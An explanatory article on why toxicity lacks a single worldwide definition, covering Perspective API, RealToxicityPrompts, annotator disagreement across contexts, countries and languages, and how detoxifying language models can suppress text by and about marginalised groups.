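# Why toxicity has no single worldwide definition, and how detoxifying language models can suppress text by and about marginalised groups

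## Toxic text, toxicity scores and detoxification

In research on language models, toxicity is the umbrella term for rude, insulting, hateful or threatening language, and detoxification is any method meant to reduce it in a model's output. The exact scope of toxicity is disputed, and people in different countries, social groups and political camps judge the same text differently. Yet most detoxification methods rely on a single set of judgements. When those judgements wrongly mark harmless text as toxic, a filter deletes it or the model learns to avoid it. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, a study from the AI company DeepMind, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that this loss fell most heavily on text by and about marginalised groups, meaning groups with little power or standing in their society.

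### What a language model learns from web text

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model gives "all" a high probability after "so long and thanks for", and "of" a very low one. To generate text, the program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train a model on the same prediction task, using billions of tokens, mostly from web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl has collected. After a wrong prediction, the training procedure changes the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the right word more probable.

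A model learns both knowledge and abuse through this procedure. It learns some arithmetic from sentences such as "the square root of 4 is 2". It learns to link professors with men from many sentences that call a professor "he", and it learns which insults tend to follow which opening words from comment threads full of insults.

Abuse makes up a small share of web text, but the exact figure depends on the classifier and on what counts as toxic. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, ran the training text of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 through an automatic toxicity classifier. It marked 4.3 per cent of the documents as toxic, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive forums. Users of /r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit restricted, had shared at least 40,000 of the training documents, and users of /r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned, had shared 4,000. For C4,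 a web collection whose makers had removed pages with words from a list of slurs and vulgar terms, Welbl and colleagues give a toxic share of 0.6 per cent. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) reports 2.1 per cent for C4 and 4.1 per cent for unfiltered Common Crawl pages, but it uses a different classifier and its definition of "toxic" also covers illegal activities and sexual content, which alone accounts for more than half of the Common Crawl figure.

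### Perspective API and its score

Both earlier measurements, of GPT-2's training text in 2020 and of C4 in 2021, used the classifier Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is "likely to make someone ...". Most research on toxic language models has used this definition or scores derived from it. The definition combines a judgement about manners with a prediction about how a reader will react, but it does not specify who that reader is.

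The service takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1. According to the documentation that Rieder and Skop (2021) quote in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, the number indicates "how likely it is that a reader would perceive the comment" as toxic. On that reading, a score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten readers would call the comment toxic, not that it is worse than a comment with a score of 0.6. "You are an idiot", which nearly everybody recognises as rude, can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, dispute that the score matches any real share of readers. Users choose a threshold above which they treat a text as toxic, and researchers have often used 0.5.

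Jigsaw built the tool for comment sections. Rieder and Skop trace it to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign, and to the worry that abuse drives people out of public conversation. Nieman Lab reported that when the tool launched in February 2017, Jigsaw was testing it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia. At the time, The New York Times opened only about a tenth of its articles to comments because its staff reviewed every comment, and it wanted a program that would let moderators sort them faster. Jigsaw advised against leaving moderation entirely to the program because such models will always make some mistakes.

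Use of Perspective grew quickly, reaching 500 million requests a day by 2021, according to VentureBeat, and the service came to cover 18 languages. Companies also began using it on language models, a purpose it wasn't designed for. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering lead Lucy Vasserman listed Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used it to check their models' output and to cut harmful text from training data. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 research papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data.

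Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool of this sort, and it offers users no help in moving to another one. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study how it scored text, but nobody will be able to score new text with it after the closure.

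### RealToxicityPrompts

The RealToxicityPrompts test made Perspective the usual measure of toxicity in language models. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's score range, because a random sample would have held very few toxic ones. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt for a model to continue. Perspective rated about 22,000 of these prompts as toxic. A model then produced 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every prompt, and Perspective scored them all.

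Two measures summarise the scores. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. If 24 continuations of a prompt score below 0.3 and the last one scores 0.62, the prompt contributes 0.62 to the average and counts towards the share of prompts that produced toxic text.

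GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.52 on non-toxic ones. The corresponding probabilities of toxicity were 0.87 and 0.50. The other models in the comparison had similar results, with probabilities of toxicity between 0.44 and 0.60 on non-toxic prompts. Some of the non-toxic prompts that led every model to produce toxic text ended in an opening quotation mark or in a phrase such as "full of", which has many rude endings in web text.

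Both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so a figure of 0.50 does not mean that half of what GPT-3 wrote was abusive. If every continuation had the same independent 2.7 per cent chance of being toxic, about half of all sets of 25 would contain at least one toxic text. Looking at the worst output is a sensible way to examine a product with millions of users, because some of them will encounter the rare bad output. But it also makes the result sensitive to the classifier's mistakes, since one harmless continuation with a wrongly high score is enough to count against the model.

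Gehman and colleagues also tested whether the toxicity came from the training text. They trained GPT-2 further on documents that Perspective had marked as toxic, then let it write without a prompt. The probability of toxicity rose from 0.33 to 0.93. The models in these experiments are now outdated, but developers still filter training data because a model's toxicity depends on it.

### Loss and perplexity

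A detoxified model may have a lower toxicity score but have become worse at something else. The usual check is to measure how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. For each token in the text, we compute −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as *p* shrinks. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A higher value of either means worse prediction.

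Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate perplexity with a language of three words: red, blue and green. The test text is "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, and a perplexity of 3, which is equivalent to choosing among three equally likely words each time. A second model, whose training text was mostly "red", gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each.

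| | Loss on each "red" | Loss on "blue" | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| Trained mostly on "red" | 0.22 | 2.30 | 0.64 | 1.89 |

The second model is clearly better on average but far worse on the word "blue", which is too rare to affect the average much. The same can happen with a dialect or topic that makes up a tiny part of the web, so researchers who want to know whom detoxification affects compute the loss separately for texts by or about different groups.

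Welbl and colleagues' main model had a loss of 2.40 per token on ordinary web text, which is a perplexity of about 11. Raising the loss by 0.1 raises perplexity by about a tenth, here from 11 to 12.2. These figures can be compared only between models that divide text into the same tokens.

### Where developers can intervene

Developers can reduce toxicity at several points. Before training, they can delete toxic documents from the training data. Afterwards, they can train the model further to change its weights, or leave the weights unchanged and adjust the probabilities of the next word as it generates text. They can also use a second program to score each finished output for toxicity and discard those that score too high. Finally, they can train an assistant, a model made for conversation, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers so that it refuses certain requests. In an example from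 Jurafsky and Martin, the assistant learns to decline when asked how to embezzle money.

These methods differ widely in cost and side effects, and a developer can combine them. All of them require a prior decision about which texts are unwanted. That decision may take the form of a classifier, a list of forbidden words, a written policy or the preferences of the people who compare answers.

### Dialects, identity mentions and reclaimed slurs

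A false positive is a harmless text that a person or program marks as toxic. In toxicity detection, false positives tend to involve the same few features of language.

One is dialect. African-American English (AAE) is a variety of English, with its own grammar and vocabulary, that many Black Americans speak and write. For example, "My phone finna die", from a tweet that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, means that the phone is about to run out of power, because "finna" marks the immediate future. Researchers often compare AAE with what they call White-aligned English (WAE), the variety typical of white American users in their datasets.

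An identity mention is a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". Gehman and colleagues note that classifiers tend to overestimate the toxicity of sentences such as "I'm a gay man", which states a fact about the speaker and insults nobody.

Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge because the word has a history as an insult. Members of the targeted group now use it among themselves with a neutral or positive meaning, as in the name of a queer book club. Whether the word is toxic depends largely on whether the writer is an insider, who belongs to the group, or an outsider, and it is often impossible to tell which from a single sentence if the author is unknown.

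### From a definition to a model

To filter training data with a classifier, developers first need a definition of toxicity. Raters use it to label a collection of comments as toxic or not, and developers train a classifier on these labels so that it can score any text. A filter then removes every text that scores above a threshold, and the language model learns from the rest. Suppose many comments containing the word "gay" are attacks, and raters correctly label them as toxic. The classifier may then treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity and give "I'm a gay man" a high score. The filter removes a blog post containing that sentence, so the model has one fewer ordinary text from which to learn how gay men write about themselves.

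## Why a definition in words does not settle which texts are toxic

The claim that nobody can define toxicity for the whole world can mean three things. It may mean that companies, lawmakers and researchers each write their own definition, that people who accept the same definition still disagree about particular texts, or that there is no agreed procedure for getting from a text to a verdict. Each of these can be true without the others. For example, two judges can apply the same statute to the same facts and disagree, and two countries can both leave speed limits to local councils and end up with different limits.

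A shared definition is easy to supply, as the wide use of Perspective's shows, but it does not by itself make people agree on which texts are toxic. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, using German tweets about the refugee crisis in Europe. They asked 56 people whether each of 20 tweets was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Of these people, 25 chosen at random saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition.

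The researchers then computed inter-rater agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. Agreement was between 0.18 and 0.29, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.80. The definition did make people stricter. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6 per cent of the tweets, compared with 17.6 per cent in the other group. The two groups still largely agreed on which tweets were the worst, with a correlation of 0.90 between the shares of people in each group who called each tweet hate speech. People seem to have ranked the tweets similarly by severity, at least on average, but set different thresholds.

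A sentence from Twitter's rules may be a poor definition, and untrained people may be poor raters. Better instructions and training do raise agreement. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), a study of Maltese news comments, compared raters who used the definition in Malta's Criminal Code with raters who answered smaller questions, such as whether a comment was negative and whether it targeted a minority. Agreement was 0.54 with the legal definition and 0.69 with the questions. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) reports that repeated training and feedback raised agreement within pairs of raters from 68.75 to 93 per cent. The 2023 figures are raw percentages, which can make agreement look better than it is when hateful posts are rare. If one rater marks 100 posts as harmless and another marks 99 of them as harmless, they agree on 99 per cent, yet their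 agreement beyond chance is 0.

A small team can learn to agree on which texts are toxic by training together on one standard. The people who write and read the posts have not had that training.

### A relation between text, speaker, audience and norms

In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) give the example of the post "Keep the hell out". A moderator who sees only this post will probably call it toxic. But the previous post asked for the name of a film with "hell out" in its title, so the reply is a harmless attempt to answer.

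People can judge the same four words differently in different places. In a town's online group, a refugee family asks about flats to rent, and a resident replies "Keep the hell out". This is hostile to the family and may well make them leave the discussion. On a forum for cave divers, a beginner asks about a dangerous cave, and an experienced diver gives the same reply. The divers take it as good advice. If they had this exchange on a church's youth forum, the moderators might delete it because they count "hell" as a swear word.

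On this view, whether a text is toxic depends on its speaker, its audience and the norms in force, as well as its words. A classifier that receives only the text must give "Keep the hell out" the same score in every context, so at any threshold it will be wrong about either the film title or the message to the refugees. More training data cannot correct this, because the input does not contain the information that separates the two cases.

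In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's 1987 theory of politeness, requests and criticism threaten the hearer's "face", or public self-image. How serious the threat is depends on the social distance between the two people, the power one has over the other, and how much their culture considers the act an imposition. "Sit down" is ordinary from a dentist to a patient but rude from a junior employee to the chair of a meeting. In *Redefining Toxicity*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) use politeness research to argue that offence depends on how an utterance fits social expectations.

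The disagreement over the film title was due to a missing fact, and anyone who learns about the film will change their mind about the reply. The divers and the church moderators, however, may know all the same facts and still disagree, because they have different norms about swearing. Social groups can disagree in a similar way, and *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that insiders and outsiders rate the same posts differently. A definition therefore has to name the people whose norms count, or use a phrase such as "by the standards of the community" and leave the verdict open until somebody says which community.

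Toxicity can depend on the setting without being arbitrary. Speeding can be defined as "driving above the posted limit" in every country, even though the limit depends on the road. Some texts, such as a threat to kill a named person and their children, would be toxic in nearly every setting where anyone is likely to post them. How many texts are toxic in some settings but not others has to be measured.

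### How often the conversation changes a label

Researchers have mostly measured the simplest part of a comment's setting, the earlier posts in the conversation. For *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues gave the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of raters. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the discussion's title and the previous comment. The label changed for 13 comments, or 5.2 per cent. Nine of these were labelled toxic only with the context, and four only without it.

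In one of the four, a user asked "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?", which looks like an attack without context. The previous comment was about a flame on top of a gay pride emblem, which another editor had said could be interpreted in an unintended way, and the user was asking how. Each group had only three raters per comment, so a few of the 13 changes may be due to chance.

Xenos and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 comments from news sites. The share of raters who called a comment toxic rose for 9.6 per cent of the comments when raters saw the previous post, and fell for 24.3 per cent. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7 per cent, which makes context look unimportant. But most comments are harmless with or without context, so they were never likely to change. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, looked at how many of these comments raters called toxic in the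 first place. It was 7.2 per cent without the previous post and 1.2 per cent with it. About five in six of the toxic labels had gone. (This is a slightly larger change than Xenos and colleagues' figure allows, presumably because the two papers turn votes into labels by different rules.)

The raters who saw the previous post were a different group, whom Xenos and colleagues had selected for accuracy, so context may not explain the whole drop. Still, context seems to matter most for comments that somebody has marked as toxic, and those are the comments a filter acts on. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes a similar drop in a set of 8,000 tweets whose raters could read the preceding thread.

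| Texts | Source | Toxic or abusive without context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Wikipedia comments | Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Two different sets of 10,000 Wikipedia comments | Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 8,000 tweets | *Graphically Speaking* | 18% | 10% |
| 9,903 news comments | Yue and Vance | 7.2% | 1.2% |

Seeing context made raters stricter on Wikipedia and more lenient on Twitter and news sites, so developers can't correct for missing context by raising or lowering a single threshold.

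Raters also disagree when they can see the whole conversation. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), fluent speakers labelled nearly 3,000 Reddit comments in Arabic, Dutch, English, German, Spanish and Turkish. Three people read each comment within its thread and decided whether others might perceive it as toxic or negative towards a person or group. Agreement ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish. These were hard cases, since a language model had picked out threads that were likely to contain hate speech. In one thread, a user asks why Ukrainian refugees think they may join a Pride parade in Warsaw when Poland isn't their country. The comment contains no insults, but its final label records a toxic implication about the refugees.

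Schouten and colleagues also reviewed 47 English comments with their raters to find out why their descriptions of the toxic implication differed. The raters often accepted each other's answers as equally correct, or as reasonable readings of an ambiguous comment. Their readings were fundamentally opposed in 0 to 9 per cent of cases, depending on the question. However, the raters had already agreed that these 47 comments were toxic, so we can't tell from this whether people who disagree about whether a comment is toxic would accept each other's views as readily.

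A language model can misjudge a reply even when it is shown the previous post. Yue and Vance had Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments. Of the comments that human raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12 per cent of those without "you" or a related form such as "your", and 51 per cent of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 per cent. Haiku marked "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are answering each other, so Haiku's labels wrongly showed toxicity rising with each level of reply. Showing it the previous post made this error larger.

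### Four families of definition

Lawyers and philosophers have worked longest on defining hate speech, a narrower concept than toxicity that mainly covers attacks on social groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* uses a scheme from the legal scholar Robert Post, who distinguishes definitions based on harm, content, the words used and dignity. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh lists the slogan "Arabs out of France" among examples of speech that countries have punished or tried to punish. It is a useful test for all four kinds of definition.

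Harm-based definitions depend on what speech does to its targets. The philosopher Susan Brison's definition covers speech that vilifies people for characteristics such as race or sex if it does so to their faces, creates a hostile or intimidating environment, or amounts to group libel. "Arabs out of France" might qualify as intimidating, depending on where it appears and who reads it. "Only French nationals should occupy France" has much the same message in a calmer tone, and it is unclear whether it would also qualify. Berezin and colleagues add that harm is a vague notion, since bad news also distresses people.

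A definition by content treats the two slogans alike. Parekh's version covers speech that expresses, encourages or incites hatred against a group distinguished by a feature such as race or religion. To apply it, we need to know whether expressing hatred depends on the speaker's feelings or on the feelings the speech is likely to arouse. We also have to separate hatred from a harsh but legitimate opinion about immigration. Post would draw that line using society's existing norms of decent argument. But a minority with little influence on those norms would then have little say in what counts as an attack on it.

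Definitions based on words are the easiest to program because they require only a list of slurs. Such a list misses "Arabs out of France" and "Women, back to the kitchen!" (the latter an example from Berezin and colleagues), since neither contains a slur. But it also flags reclaimed slurs and novels that quote racists.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends the dignity view, which holds that hate speech undermines its targets' standing as equal members of society. Germany's criminal code has a similar provision. The slogan plausibly fits this definition, since it denies that Arab residents belong in the country. But a great deal of political speech questions the standing of some group, and the definition gives little help in deciding when this goes too far.

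Only the definition based on the words a text contains avoids a judgement about audiences or norms, and it makes the crudest mistakes. The other definitions require that judgement in the cases where people disagree.

The philosopher Alexander Brown (2017) argues in *What is Hate Speech?* that the search for a single definition is mistaken because the term "hate speech" is "systematically ambiguous". This is a stronger claim than that people disagree about its meaning, since if they only disagreed, one of them could be right. When the legal scholar Mari Matsuda and others introduced the term in the late 1980s, its core meaning was racist insult. People now use it for many things that are neither racist nor insulting.

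A definition that lists all these uses, joined by "or", is hard to complete, even though this works for "jade", which means either of two minerals. Brown argues that whenever we think the list is complete, we come across something else that most speakers would call hate speech. Brown compares hate speech to Wittgenstein's example of games. Chess, football and patience have no single feature in common, but each resembles some of the others, and people learn the word "game" from examples. The same is plausible for toxicity, which covers rudeness and threats as well as hate speech, although Brown doesn't discuss it.

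Brown's argument is about ordinary language, and he accepts that the law is different. A criminal offence needs clear boundaries so that people can tell in advance what would break the law. A filter needs them too, because it must keep or remove each text. Its developers can write a precise definition, and *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) recommends writing one for each task, with explicit choices about, for example, which groups count as targets and whether the speaker's identity is relevant. This makes the choices visible, but people who would have chosen differently have no reason to accept the filter's decisions.

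### Toxicity as a community's reaction

Berezin and colleagues make the strongest case that a general definition is possible. They accept that toxicity depends on context, so they define toxic speech as speech that, in its context, "causes stress through contradiction of accepted morality and norms of communication". Both the stress and the broken norm are necessary. Bad news causes stress without breaking a norm, so it isn't toxic. An obscene message in Chinese to somebody who can't read Chinese causes no stress, so it has low toxicity, whatever the sender intended. Berezin and colleagues consider stress an objective basis for the definition because researchers can measure it in the body, for example through the hormone cortisol.

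Nobody can take saliva samples from millions of Reddit users, so they use replies as a substitute. Their measure, PONOS (Proportion Of Negative Observed Sentiments), is the share of replies to a post that are negative:

PONOS(*x*) = number of negative replies to *x* / number of all replies to *x*

Suppose a post receives eight replies, of which five are negative, one is neutral and two are positive. Its PONOS is 5/8, or 0.625. Berezin and colleagues treat a post as toxic if its PONOS is at least 0.5, so this one counts as toxic. One variant subtracts the number of negative replies from the number of positive ones and divides by the total, which gives (2 − 5)/8, or −0.375. Others count only the earliest replies or give some users' replies more weight.

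The researchers tried the measure on 401,931 posts and almost 16 million comments from r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a Reddit forum with 5.8 million members whose guidelines encourage African-American English. A language model judged whether each reply was negative. The researchers chose this model by comparing several models' judgements of 273 replies with those of four Black American raters, whose agreement with one another was 0.48.

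The next task was to predict, from a post alone, whether the forum would react badly. The best method used a language model trained further on the forum's own posts and replies. The model wrote likely replies to a new post, and the sentiment model then scored them. This method reached an F1 of 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged posts that are toxic with the share of toxic posts that are flagged. Perspective reached 0.33 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.34. Simulated replies from a model without the extra training on the forum reached only 0.27.

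The comparison is less damaging to Perspective than it looks, because it treated the PONOS verdicts as the correct answers, and Perspective's developers never designed it to predict negative replies on this forum. The individual errors are more informative. Berezin and colleagues found affectionate jokes with the n-word and expressions of pride in being Black among the posts that every existing tool flagged but that drew no negative replies. For these posts, the forum's reaction is surely a better guide than Perspective's score of whether they are toxic.

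The opposite errors show that PONOS can count an ordinary argument as toxicity, although the definition behind it would not. One post that drew only negative replies was "Employees shouldn't be paid proportionally to profit." Every existing tool rated it harmless. The post politely states an unpopular opinion, and it's hard to see which norm of communication it breaks. PONOS can count it as toxic because the formula doesn't test whether a post breaks a norm, and the instructions for the sentiment model listed disagreement and critique among the signs of a negative reply.

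People anywhere, whether in Lagos, Warsaw or Jakarta, could apply PONOS by counting negative replies in the same way, but their verdicts would be local. Berezin and colleagues describe PONOS as "not a universal measure of toxicity" and accept that a post one community finds toxic may be normal in another. Their proposal therefore answers only the claim that no shared procedure is possible.

The procedure has a serious weakness where a majority dislikes a minority. Suppose a man writes, "My husband and I adopted our son today." On a forum for gay parents, all ten replies are congratulations, so the post has a PONOS of 0. On a forum where most members disapprove of same-sex marriage, seven of nine replies are hostile, so the PONOS is 0.78 and the post counts as toxic. A racist joke that gets only approving replies on a racist forum also has a PONOS of 0. Using the definition in words instead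 of the formula doesn't help much, because the man's marriage also violates the second forum's "accepted morality".

Berezin and colleagues recognise that decisions based only on PONOS could silence dissent, and they want moderators to treat a high score as a reason for human review. They also suggest giving more weight to the replies of vulnerable users. If the two friendly replies on the second forum came from gay members and each counted five times, the score would fall to 7/(7 + 10), or 0.41, and the post would no longer count as toxic. But the formula doesn't specify the weights, so the people who choose them decide whose norms count.

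Many web pages in a training collection have no replies, so a developer detoxifying a language model would also have to choose which community to imitate and then simulate its replies.

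## How judgements of offensive language differ between countries and languages

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive English comments were. They grouped the countries into eight regions, including Latin America, Western Europe and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

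These comments were more contentious than most online writing. The researchers took them from Jigsaw's labelled collections and chose half because the original raters had tended to disagree about them. Another 40 per cent mentioned a gender, religion or sexual orientation, and the rest contained moral language.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, a companion study of the same ratings by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, found that people in the Arab countries and Latin America were the most easily offended, with average ratings of 1.19 and 1.13 on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere, at 0.80 each. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. Half of the raters saw a definition of "extremely offensive", which narrowed the regional differences only slightly.

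The largest gap, 0.39 points, is small compared with the spread within each region, where the standard deviation was between 1.2 and 1.5 points. Differences between individual raters accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9 per cent and differences between regions for 0.7 per cent. The rest came from the comments themselves or had no identified source. A person's last few ratings are therefore a far better guide to how harshly they will rate the next comment than where they live.

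### How far moral values explain the differences

The raters also filled in a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. One of its statements on care is "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard". Davani and colleagues then estimated how much of the regional differences in judgements of offensiveness could be explained by regional differences in each value. Only care and purity had significant effects, and both were small, at an estimated 0.034 and 0.007 points. Moral values, at least as this questionnaire measures them, seem to leave most of the gap between regions unexplained.

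Moral values better explain why people in the same country disagree. For each point that people scored above their national average on care, measured from 1 to 5, they tended to rate text 0.14 points more offensive. Two people in the same country with care scores of 4.5 and 2.5 would therefore differ by 0.28 points on average, nearly three quarters of the gap between the most and least sensitive regions. The association with purity was weaker, at 0.05 per point.

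Davani and colleagues conclude that ratings depend mainly on people's own moral values and less on the norms of their country. The evidence that country norms matter less is weak. The estimated effect of a country's average care score was larger than that of a person's own score, at 0.27, but it was not statistically significant because there were only 21 countries to compare. The Chinese sample was also unusual. Its average rating was below 0.6, compared with more than 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina, and two thirds of its members were between 30 and 50 years old. The researchers could not tell whether the low ratings reflected Chinese norms or an unusual group of raters, although their main results held without China.

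Regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned social groups, even more than about comments chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them. One commenter asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes "God's law". Most raters in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the Indian region called this offensive, while most in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere did not, so the split was not between the West and everyone else. But a region's result for one comment could be based on only three raters, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single example.

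Perspective's scores don't fit that contrast either. They correlated best with the majority verdicts from Latin America and the Arab countries and worst with those from Oceania and the Sinosphere, so an American classifier does not simply apply American norms. Davani and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises partly because companies recruit many of their raters in poorer countries.

### The same posts in five English-speaking countries

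People can also disagree because some don't know a local word or event. To study this, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called CREHate, described in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. They took 980 posts from an existing, mostly American collection and gathered 600 more from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa, using words that local people had listed for groups often targeted by hate. Five people from each of these four countries and the United States then judged whether each post was hate speech, and the majority view in each country became that country's label.

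All five countries gave the same label to 56.2 per cent of the 1,580 posts. Four of the five agreed on another 25.5 per cent, and the countries split three to two on the remaining 18.3 per cent. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8 per cent of posts on average, ranging from 74.0 per cent for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7 per cent for Australia and Britain.

Even two panels of five people from the same place will disagree on some posts. Lee and colleagues estimated how often by repeatedly drawing two random panels from the 25 ratings of each post, regardless of country. These panels agreed on 81 per cent of posts. Pairs of national panels therefore disagreed only about two percentage points more often than random ones, although the random panels mixed countries and so already included some national differences. Nationality clearly matters for pairs such as Singapore and South Africa, but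 the figure of 56.2 per cent reflects disagreement between individuals over posts that are hard to judge more than it reflects cultural difference.

Singapore's labels differed most from those of the other countries. Its raters also came from a different recruitment platform, so we can't be sure how much of the difference is due to the country itself.

To find out why countries disagreed, two of the researchers read 400 of the 692 posts with split labels. They attributed 44.3 per cent of the disagreement to ambiguity and 37.5 per cent to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by strong opinions on a divisive topic, swearing and missing information. One sarcastic post was "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?" The researchers inferred these reasons from the posts without asking the raters.

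Countries agreed less on the locally collected posts (76.2 per cent) than on the mostly American ones (80.5 per cent). One post used a slur for Aboriginal Australians. The Australian, British and South African panels labelled it as hate, but the Singaporean and American panels did not, perhaps because they didn't recognise the word. In another post, somebody from Singapore called the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays "kinda sickening". The Australian and British panels labelled it as hate, but the Singaporean panel did not. Local knowledge may have made the Singaporeans better judges of the post, but Malays are a minority in Singapore, and a panel of five may not have included any.

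### What people condemn almost everywhere

Studies of contested comments make countries look further apart than they would across the full range of harmful content. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam, in each country's main language. Each person judged a random 33 of 66 kinds of content. For each kind, they imagined a post, such as one that says "people from a certain country are insects", and said how much they would fine its author and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers combined the two amounts to rank the 66 kinds by severity for each country.

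Any two countries' rankings correlated at between 0.63 and 0.89, which is considerable agreement. The table gives the median rank of several categories, from 1 (most severe) to 66 (least severe).

| Category | All respondents | Country that ranked it most severe | Country that ranked it least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups, such as child exploitation | 10 | United States, 5.5 | Egypt, 18.5 |
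| Mass-scale harm, such as terrorism | 23 | Egypt, 15 | Turkey, 42 |
| Violence | 31 | United States, 23 | Philippines, 46 |
| Sexual content | 36 | Egypt, 21.5 | Vietnam, 43.5 |
| Platform abuse and spam | 60.5 | Indonesia and Vietnam, 56.5 | Egypt and Turkey, 61.5 |

In all eight countries, the six kinds of content ranked most severe included at least one that harms vulnerable people, and most of the six were mass-scale harms such as terrorism or the sale of human organs. Clickbait ranked last or second to last in every country. Countries disagreed mostly about the middle of the list. Their ranks for the sexualisation of minors and for depictions of self-injury differed by up to 45 places, and for sexually explicit language by up to 43. So people in every country wanted to protect children, but they disagreed about how serious some threats to children are.

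This agreement does little to help define toxicity. Much of the content that people everywhere condemned consists of images or evidence of a crime, which a company would remove regardless of its views on rude language. Jiang and colleagues also asked about hypothetical posts that were clearly labelled, so people who agree that hate speech is serious may still disagree about whether the remark about Malays is hate speech.

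### Why a translated text can need a new label

A text's toxicity label often changes when people judge a version of it in another language. This matters because developers have far more labelled text in English than in other languages, and may be tempted to translate it and keep the labels. *RTP-LX*, a dataset by de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, contains versions of the same texts in many languages, and three people from each place label the local version. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared the English and local labels for 200 of these texts in 38 languages and regional varieties. The local toxicity label, on a five-level scale, differed from the English one in 54 per cent of cases, and by two levels or more in 17 per cent of cases. Local raters were more lenient than the English-language raters on average. Slovak labels matched the English ones least often, at 23 per cent,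 and Brazilian Portuguese labels most often, at 58 per cent.

Labels for self-harm differed in only about 2 per cent of cases, and those for violence in 14 per cent. These categories had three levels instead of five, which makes it easier to agree, and probably few of the texts mentioned self-harm. A second group of three English speakers would also have disagreed with the first on some texts, but Šuppa and Kopčan don't report how many. The 54 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the effect of language and culture. Even so, a developer who copied the English labels would be wrong about local opinion more than half the time.

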